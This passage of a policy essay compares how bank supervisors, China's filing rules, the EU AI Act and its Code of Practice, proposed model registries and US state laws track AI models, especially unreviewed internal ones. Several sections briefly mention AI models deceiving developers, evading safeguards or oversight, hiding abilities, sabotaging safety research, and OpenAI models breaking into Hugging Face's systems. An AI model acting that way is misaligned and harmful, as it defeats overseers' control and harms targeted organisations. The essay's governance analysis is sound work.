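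Each model should also have one named owner who is accountable for it. At JPMorgan, the modeller, his manager, the risk staff and the validators all had a part in the new VaR model, but none of them made sure the promised automation happened. An owner at an AI developer would need to know which version is running and whether its review still applies. The owner should not also approve the review.

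The inventory should follow a model from development to retirement. If a developer adds a model only at launch, the inventory will omit versions that its own engineers have used for months. Retired models should stay in the inventory because someone can switch an old one back on, or an investigator may need to know what was running on a particular date.

Bank supervision would be harder to copy. Large American banks have permanently assigned examiners with a legal right to see internal records. An AI regulator that receives a published framework and a few reports each year cannot ask to see the spreadsheet. The OCC's failure to follow up in January 2012 shows that access is not enough, but access did give someone outside the bank the information before the losses became public.

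AI models also change faster than bank models, though bank models are not always stable. According to a news report reposted by the advocacy group Better Markets, JPMorgan used at least four VaR models for this portfolio in little more than a year. That is roughly one every four months. The hypothetical developer with 40 variants a year makes a new one about every nine days, so an annual check of its inventory could miss models that were created and retired between checks.

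Bank validators have another advantage, because they can check every day whether losses exceeded the VaR estimate. A safety review of an AI model may concern a disaster that has never happened, and a year without one is weak evidence that the review was right.

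## Registering each product: China's filings and the EU's model reports

Bank supervisors leave the list of models with the bank, while China and the European Union require companies to send an authority information about individual products, which gives the authority its own list. China registers services that the public can use. The EU collects a report on each of the most advanced models, along with a document on how the developer manages risk across all of them. Both authorities depend on companies to report their products, and neither system reliably covers models that never reach a customer.

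### What a company files in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, explains that the measures regulate the service, not the underlying model.

The Measures apply only to generative AI offered to the public in China, so a company must first decide whether its service is covered. It must then decide whether the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", the test in Article 17. The phrase is vague, but a chatbot that answers the public's questions about current events is an obvious candidate. If the service meets the test, the company must complete a government security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before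 opening the service to the public. During inspections, regulators also collect information on the sources of the training data, how the algorithm works and the company's safety controls.

The assessment concentrates on what the service will and will not produce, so a Chinese chatbot could meet every filing requirement without any official having tested its ability to break into computer networks. To test for dangerous capabilities like this, China would need new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence a company must file. Hogue-Spears notes that the assessment also comes with political obligations that American companies would refuse.

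Regulating the service also affects what a filing shows about the model. Suppose a company builds a homework tutor on another firm's filed model. The tutor is a separate service, and the other firm's filing doesn't describe its users or instructions. One chatbot can also run on several models in succession. Hogue-Spears lists tighter control of changes after retraining among the things China could add to the existing filing, which suggests that the present rules are fairly loose about such changes. If so, a company that replaced the model behind a filed chatbot might have a valid filing for the service but no review of the new model.

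The Measures don't cover research or internal tools. By April 2025, 346 generative AI services had filed with the regulator, about 17 a month since the rules began. That figure is now 18 months old. It is also a count of services, so it can't be used to work out how many models Chinese companies have or how many they use only internally.

Unfiled public services should be fairly easy to find. An official can search an app store for chatbots and compare the results with the register, which tests the register's completeness because the store compiles its catalogue independently. This check doesn't work for internal tools, which appear in no catalogue and don't need to be filed. Chinese officials do take an interest in unreleased models, but outside the filing process. In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their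 most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act applies to models as well as the products companies build from them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means those that match or exceed the most advanced models available. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

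A developer must notify the Commission when it has such a model, and the Commission can also designate one itself. A developer that disagrees may ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Journalists and customers could use the list to look for an advanced model that is on sale but not listed. They could not use it to look for missing variants, because the Commission generally counts a developer's modified versions as the same model.

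The developer's next obligations depend partly on whether it has signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter requires one document about the firm and another about each model.

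### One framework for the firm, one report for each model

The firm-level document is the safety framework. Under the Code, the developer must use it to set out the safeguards each level of risk requires and who is responsible, and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The developer must also list the points at which staff will run quick extra tests, such as after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access to the model.

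At least once a year, the developer must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The second check must cover any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, so a signatory that skipped a review is supposed to record that. But the Code's rule on sending documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, mentions only the framework and its updates, not the yearly check.

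The model report is much more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text, lists everything the report must contain. The developer must describe the model and how it differs from the firm's other models, explain why it considers the risks acceptable, and state what conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must give the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and attach any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

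The most useful requirement for finding unreviewed models is that the report must describe the versions the developer sells or uses, including how their risks and safeguards differ. An inspector could compare those versions with the firm's records of what was running. Counting reports would be misleading, because a developer may cover several models in one report if readers could not understand the assessment of one without the others.

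The Code sets these deadlines:

| What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Finalise its framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before releasing the model |
| Give the AI Office the framework or an update to it | Within five business days of finalising it |
| Check that the framework is adequate and that the firm follows it | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt either |
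| Give the AI Office the report on a new model | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update the report after a deliberate change that undermines the case for the model's safety | Before the change reaches the market |
| Update the report on one of its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Give the AI Office an updated report | Within five business days of finalising it |

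A developer can get the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model but need not include the test results. A model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence for that decision.

The AI Office receives the report, but the Code does not make the Office's approval a condition of release either. The process is closer to product-level registration with extensive documentation than to the FDA's approval of drugs. The developer carries out the model-level review and decides whether the result is good enough.

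### Who decides that a change matters

A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include changes to the model, a serious incident, and better test methods that make the old results unreliable. The developer judges what is material, so a model can change gradually without its report being updated.

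It is easy to underestimate how much small improvements add up. If a developer improves a model's score on some dangerous task by 3% each month, the score is about 19% higher after six months, even though no single update looks important.

The developer's discretion has some limits, because the developer must state in the original report when its reasoning would stop holding. If it wrote that the model was acceptable as long as the model could not browse the web, it can hardly claim later that adding a browser was a minor change. The quick tests named in the framework also limit this discretion, provided that the developer sets the trigger points close enough together.

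The six-month deadline also covers some gradual change, but only for models that are among the developer's most capable on the market. Even these are exempt if their capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. Mid-range models have no fixed deadline, so the report for one that has changed a lot could go without an update for years if the developer never judges a change to be material.

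### Lighter treatment for similar models

The Code lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model" so that it doesn't have to test every related model from scratch. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet, it can rely on much of the work it has already done.

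To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the new model must pass three tests for each risk. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. Second, the model's scores on quick benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. A copy of a reviewed model with its safeguards removed should fail the third test, even though its benchmark scores might be identical.

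If a model passes, the developer still has to justify the comparison in a model report, but it can do without independent outside evaluators and is exempt from the six-month update. This can save a lot of time, since the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Skipping outside evaluators also removes the only people in the process who do not work for the developer.

The reference model used in the comparison must normally have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. But a model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The developer must know that model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore get lighter treatment because it resembles an older one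 that nobody tested to the Code's standard.

The Code seems to guard against a chain of comparisons in which model B resembles A, C resembles B, and so on until F no longer resembles A. A newer reference model needs a full assessment, so B may not qualify if it had only a reduced one. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it left out, and the dependent model can stay on sale in the meantime.

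### Does the Act cover models that nobody sells?

The AI Act was written mainly for products, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a developer has not released. This can matter even for models that are later released. According to Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

A hypothetical developer builds Borealis, a model too expensive to sell, into a coding assistant for its engineers in San Francisco and Dublin. Under the Act, the assistant is an AI system and Borealis is a model. The Act covers a system when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. The Act therefore appears to cover the assistant in Dublin.

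Borealis is a harder case, because the Act covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and the developer could argue that it has never offered Borealis to anyone. Pistillo's first reply is to read "placing on the market" broadly, so that any use in a business setting counts. He admits that this strains the ordinary meaning and leaves hardly any difference between the two phrases. His better argument rests on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Under that recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. On this reading, launching the assistant in Dublin also brings Borealis under the Act.

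The same recital also supports the other side, saying that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise takes the view that internal use counts if it is essential to providing something to others or affects people's rights. The law firm Freshfields also lists use for internal processes among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market.

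So the question is whether Borealis is essential to something the developer sells. If it writes most of the code for the company's commercial chatbot, there is a good case that it is. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A developer could reply that its engineers would do the work without the model, only more slowly. Neither the recital nor the FAQ specifies how much slower they would have to be for the model to count as essential.

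The Act's research exemption, Article 2(6), excludes AI that a provider has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, though a developer whose engineers do AI research might hope to rely on it. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department has more than one purpose. Another recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo argues that the Act covers product-oriented research once the system is in service.

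The Act defines neither kind of research, so he borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product development. The AI equivalent of laboratory work might be deliberately training a model to misbehave to study the fault. Using Borealis to build next year's commercial model would be product development.

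This analogy is sensible, but a court does not have to accept it. Pistillo mentions that other authors draw on EU data protection law, where a recital says scientific research should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that preferred this comparison might exempt more of what AI developers do, but the words "sole purpose" would still make it hard to exempt a model with many uses.

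Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo would apply this exclusion only until internal deployment begins. The rule is clear, but the date deployment began may be hard to establish. The engineers might first try Borealis on old bugs, then let it repair a few real ones, and depend on it by the third month. The developer may have no launch date on record because there was no distinct launch.

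The meaning of "in the Union" is also unclear, according to Pistillo. If the assistant were withdrawn from Dublin and kept in San Francisco, the developer would no longer be supplying the system for its own use in the Union. But the Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the Union, so sending the assistant's research results to the Dublin office might bring it back under the Act.

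He also argues from the Act's purpose that if it covered internal systems but excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate the weaker systems and leave out the strongest. He acknowledges the counter-argument that legislators gave general-purpose models lighter duties than systems, so they may have intended this odd result. On the text, his case for covering Borealis is stronger than the case against, mainly because coding assistants and similar tools are systems. But it relies on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override one.

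A signatory must submit a model report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for systems used only internally, the AI Office mainly receives the firm's framework, which describes processes in general terms. If recital 97 applies as Pistillo suggests, putting the coding assistant into service should trigger a report on Borealis. If it doesn't, the AI Office may know how the developer says it assesses models but never learn that Borealis exists.

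The Commission has not clarified this. In its questions and answers on the Code, it promised that the AI Office would explain what developers must do before a model reaches the market, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines that followed. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) discusses the case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

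### What the Commission can enforce

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The office's new powers include requesting information, getting access to models and recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

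The AI Office could request a list of every version a developer had used since January, with the date of each review. If it had access to a model, its staff could test whether a reported result was right. A recall would take a dangerous model off the market, but would do little about a model that had never been put on the market.

Kwon and Casper point out that a power to demand documents works only if officials know which documents to ask for and from whom. Officials may learn this from a complaint, an incident or a former employee. Otherwise, an official who has never heard of Borealis is unlikely to ask for its test results. A request for all versions in use would be better, because the official would not need to know any version's name.

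In early October 2026 these powers were only two months old. *The EU Code of Practice* had predicted gradual enforcement, with the AI Office prioritizing some areas. Staffing is one reason to expect this. When the Code came out in 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only independent source on a model that has no users outside the company.

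### The case for a model registry

Some researchers want governments to keep a register of advanced models whether or not they impose other rules. Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed one in July 2023. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, works out the idea in detail, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates it. These are versions of one proposal, so their agreement is not independent support.

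The basic argument is that a government can't regulate what it can't see. Governments already register cars, pesticides, medical devices and companies, often before deciding on any further rules. An AI register would similarly require a developer to report, before deploying a model in the country, how much computation and data it had used, what tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass a test or obtain a licence. Hadfield would keep the information confidential to the government, which should make companies more willing to provide it.

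Under the proposal, businesses that buy access to a model would also have to check that it was registered, much as employers must check that a new recruit is allowed to work, and would face penalties if they didn't. An unregistered model would then be hard to sell, and the government would have thousands of customers checking on its behalf. Officials could quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might need to check a model's status with every request. McKernon and colleagues would add fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover.

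### Thresholds and lists that go out of date

A register needs a rule for which models it covers. Hadfield and her co-authors suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that size because governments' knowledge ended there, and they expected to move the threshold later. They did not claim that danger began at that size.

Developers can aim to stay just under a threshold based on size. If the threshold is 10^25 training operations, a developer can stop at 9 × 10^24 and get better results by improving its data or using more computation when the model answers. It may do this simply to save money. The resulting model may still be very capable, as o1-mini was.

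A fixed threshold can also become too low. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face its strictest duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. A small office that receives hundreds of long reports will not read most of them closely. The same experts suggested raising the threshold, making it easier for developers to contest the presumption, or taking capabilities into account. Raising the threshold would shorten the register but also exclude more small, capable models. A capability test fits the purpose better, but someone has to test each model to find out whether it belongs on the register.

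Entries also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The hypothetical firm with 40 variants a year would make about 20 of them between updates. More frequent updates would help, though they would take the developer some extra work. Creating an entry automatically whenever a new version goes into service would help more, because it would not depend on anyone remembering to file.

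McKernon and colleagues would also reduce paperwork by letting developers group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable member in each measurable respect. This is reasonable for a small, cheap version of a large model, but it works badly for a copy with its safeguards removed, which may be much more dangerous than the original even if it scores no higher on any test of ability. A register that grouped models this way would need a separate entry for any variant with weaker safeguards.

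Customers can confirm that a model's name is on the register, but they need other evidence to tell whether the registered model is the one they are using. Internal models have no customers, so 24 of the 40 variants would never face a customer's check. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to verify registration for purely internal use.

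## Regulating the developer: California, New York and Illinois

A register of models needs a rule for what counts as a separate model, and companies can exploit any such rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by regulating the few large companies that build the most advanced AI, whatever models they make. California, New York and Illinois have adopted part of this idea, with laws that place the heaviest duties on large developers and leave each developer to write the safety rules it must follow. California's law has already led to a dispute over several models that OpenAI tested, but perhaps not in the way it had promised.

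### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer, because it keeps running its models after release and a weakness in one of its systems can spread to the others. It makes sense to approve each drug because the manufacturer can do little to make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight.

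Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each could pass a review on its own.

They would also stop using training computation to decide whom the law covers, partly because it is hard to measure. It is unclear whether to count work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or computation used to generate artificial training data. Companies would have an incentive to pick the answers that kept their models below the threshold.

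Their example of a better trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. A company could try to avoid it by splitting the spending among subsidiaries, but the law can already treat related companies as one, and the split would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They worry more that smaller companies may one day build dangerous models too, and admit they have no very good answer.

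Both men wrote as outside researchers in 2025. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say Ball now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

### Would it reveal a missing model?

Under their proposal, a developer might have to disclose regularly whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between these regular disclosures, it might also have to disclose any big decision likely to increase capabilities or risk substantially. These requirements would cover internal models, and would still apply if the developer called a new model an update.

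But a developer can disclose only what it has discovered. Suppose the hypothetical firm with 40 variants a year let three skip review. It could truthfully report that it had found nothing alarming and describe the tests it ran on the other 37. Unless the firm also had to list its variants, the regulator would have no reason to ask about the three.

Ball and Ramakrishnan come close to a solution in their proposal for model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. They would let a developer group its models however it liked, as long as an up-to-date spec covered every model available to the public. A regulator could require the same of safety reviews and extend the rule to internal models. An inspector who found a running model could then ask which review covered it. A developer might still use one review for too many models, but it would have to state in writing that the review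 covered them all.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 uses both kinds of trigger. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the online archive AGORA, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and had $100 million in revenue would exceed Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold but would not count as large in California.

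Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties than large ones. When they release a frontier model, they must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

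A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it reviews a model before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside evaluators. The state does not set the tests or the thresholds. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days of making it. For up to 30 days, an outsider could therefore be checking a release against rules the developer has already replaced.

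The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this approach "very light-touch" in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Governor had vetoed a much broader bill, SB 1047, the year before.

The 10^26 threshold may become less selective. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

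SB 53 does not create a list of models. Developers publish their release reports on their own websites, and the law does not require any agency to collect them. A researcher could compile a list from these reports, but it would leave out every model whose developer had failed to publish a report.

### What "any assessment" leaves out

A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries, which need only cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

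Suppose engineers at a large developer use five unreleased frontier models in one quarter, and the safety team assesses two of them. The developer can comply by summarising those two assessments. It doesn't have to name the other three models or explain why nobody assessed them. If the team assessed none of the five, the clause doesn't clearly require the developer to send anything, even a note saying so. If the developer sent nothing, the office could not tell whether the company had used no new models or had used them without assessing them.

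The duty to review comes from the developer's own framework. A developer that committed in its framework to reviewing an internal model and then skipped the review would be breaking the law, but the quarterly summary would not show the violation.

It would help a lot if California changed the wording slightly to require a list of every frontier model a developer has used internally since its last report, with the date of each model's review or a statement that it had none. At present, a developer can stay silent about an unreviewed model. With a mandatory list, it would have to admit the missed review or risk a penalty for hiding it, because SB 53 already forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

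The state's reporting portal does not fill the gap. The California Office of Emergency Services' page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists two kinds of submission: incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. California exempts the summaries from its public-records law. There are good security reasons for this, but journalists therefore cannot compare the summaries with what former employees say was running.

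### Incidents and whistleblowers

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Using a model without a review does not count as an incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes injury or death, leads to a disaster the law defines as catastrophic, or involves the model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use, so officials might first learn of an internal model from a report, but only after a serious incident.

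An employee could alert the authorities much earlier. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The first ground is especially useful for finding unreviewed models, because a tester who knows that a model went into use without a promised review can report the broken promise without proving that the model is dangerous.

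If an employee shows that their report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. They must normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

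The rules on reporting danger also cover more models than the rest of the law. They apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A covered employee could therefore report a small but dangerous model that the company had no duty to describe in a release report.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee is narrow, though. An engineer who builds an internal variant and connects it to the company's code may know better than anyone that it had no review, but may have no formal responsibility for safety and so may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. SB 53 also does little for an employee who has only heard that a model exists and can't find out whether anyone tested it.

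### New York and Illinois

New York's law begins on 1 January 2027. The Governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its frameworks and release reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, although New York's text asks for a description "in detail". The main differences between the three states are in who receives the reports and how quickly:

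| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties delayed until 2028 |
| Receives summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
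| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower rules in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |

New York also has firm-level registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the new office does not have to judge whether the developer is safe. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years and whenever it transfers ownership of a frontier model, although the statement does not have to identify any model.

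The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. Someone could use the list to find an unregistered company, but not to find out how many models a registered company has.

New York may be able to fix this without a new law by requiring a model inventory. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. If the office added the inventory to the statement, a developer might object that the legislature listed only facts about the company, so requiring a separate report would be easier to defend. New York's rule on quarterly summaries is also slightly stronger than California's, because the office must agree to any different schedule, but it still requires summaries only of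 "any assessment".

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's Governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, and the law includes confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise safety concerns. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes internal-use reports much like California's, in which developers regularly summarise their risk assessments. Under the Illinois General Assembly's pre-enactment bill, *SB0315*, a developer's framework sets how large a modification must be to require a new report, as in California.

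Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### The federal position

Federal policy could remove these laws before the states have much experience with them. A White House executive order seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. On 20 March 2026 the White House also recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

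SB 53 has no effect where federal law overrides it. Tam noted that federal safeguards are only voluntary. If Congress followed the White House's recommendations, California could therefore lose its release reports and internal-risk summaries without any federal agency receiving similar information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope instead that California's experience will provide evidence for a federal law.

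### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The first prominent dispute under California's SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules it had used before the law.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, claimed that under those rules a high cybersecurity rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place for the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently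 for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI also said that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. The Midas Project complained that the test results should have led to safeguards that OpenAI didn't apply. It did not claim that OpenAI had released an untested model.

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's side, adds that two other outside writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. She also notes that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

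The timing of OpenAI's explanation counts against the company. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. If OpenAI knew its rule was unclear, it could have amended the rule before the release instead of explaining it in the model's safety report.

OpenAI's evidence also had a problem. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This makes the company's confidence harder to accept without an outside check, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

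### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. It kept the separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes risk tiers numbered one to three for most of them.

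In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September). The cards also had no sections on the four kinds of risk.

OpenAI had also published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. The Midas Project's strongest point is its claim that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. If the new framework required that assessment and OpenAI did not carry it out, all three releases lacked a review of one of the four main risks.

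OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with particular legal requirements. But OpenAI named the newer document as its framework under California's law, so a good result under the Preparedness Framework does not settle whether the company complied.

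Both sides could cite OpenAI's wording. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it considerable discretion. It later writes, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category of risk when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

The case for a breach also differs between the four risks. For harmful manipulation, a missing tier is weak evidence of a breach, because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and describes no tiers. OpenAI sets out detailed tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, so a missing tier is harder to explain for those risks. It also has tiers for loss of control, but describes most of that scheme as exploratory.

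A system card shows only what OpenAI published, so the company may have assigned tiers privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and their results, by the time it releases a model. A developer may remove sensitive details, but it must then generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General could ask for the dated records of any tiers OpenAI assigned, which would show whether the company had failed to make the assessments or only failed to publish them.

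The new framework also has a gap that system cards could not reveal. OpenAI applies its assessment process to models it has released. It also applies the process "in some cases" to internal models, for the risk that they will get around human oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mentions getting around oversight as one example. An internal model could therefore create another kind of catastrophic risk, such as making it easier to build a biological weapon, without clearly falling under the process OpenAI describes.

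### Enforcing a company's own promises

According to Gallagher, Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. She argues that the framework defines levels of risk but doesn't tie them to binding safeguards. Outsiders who want to know whether a developer has broken the law must first work out which of its documents is binding.

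A law that enforces a company's own promises can also encourage companies to make vaguer ones. If California penalised OpenAI over the missing tiers, another developer might leave tiers out of its framework. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in American accounting. She also reports Ball's contrary view that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to write good ones. Requiring a developer to name the framework it used for each model would avoid most of that disagreement, because the state would not have to choose the tests.

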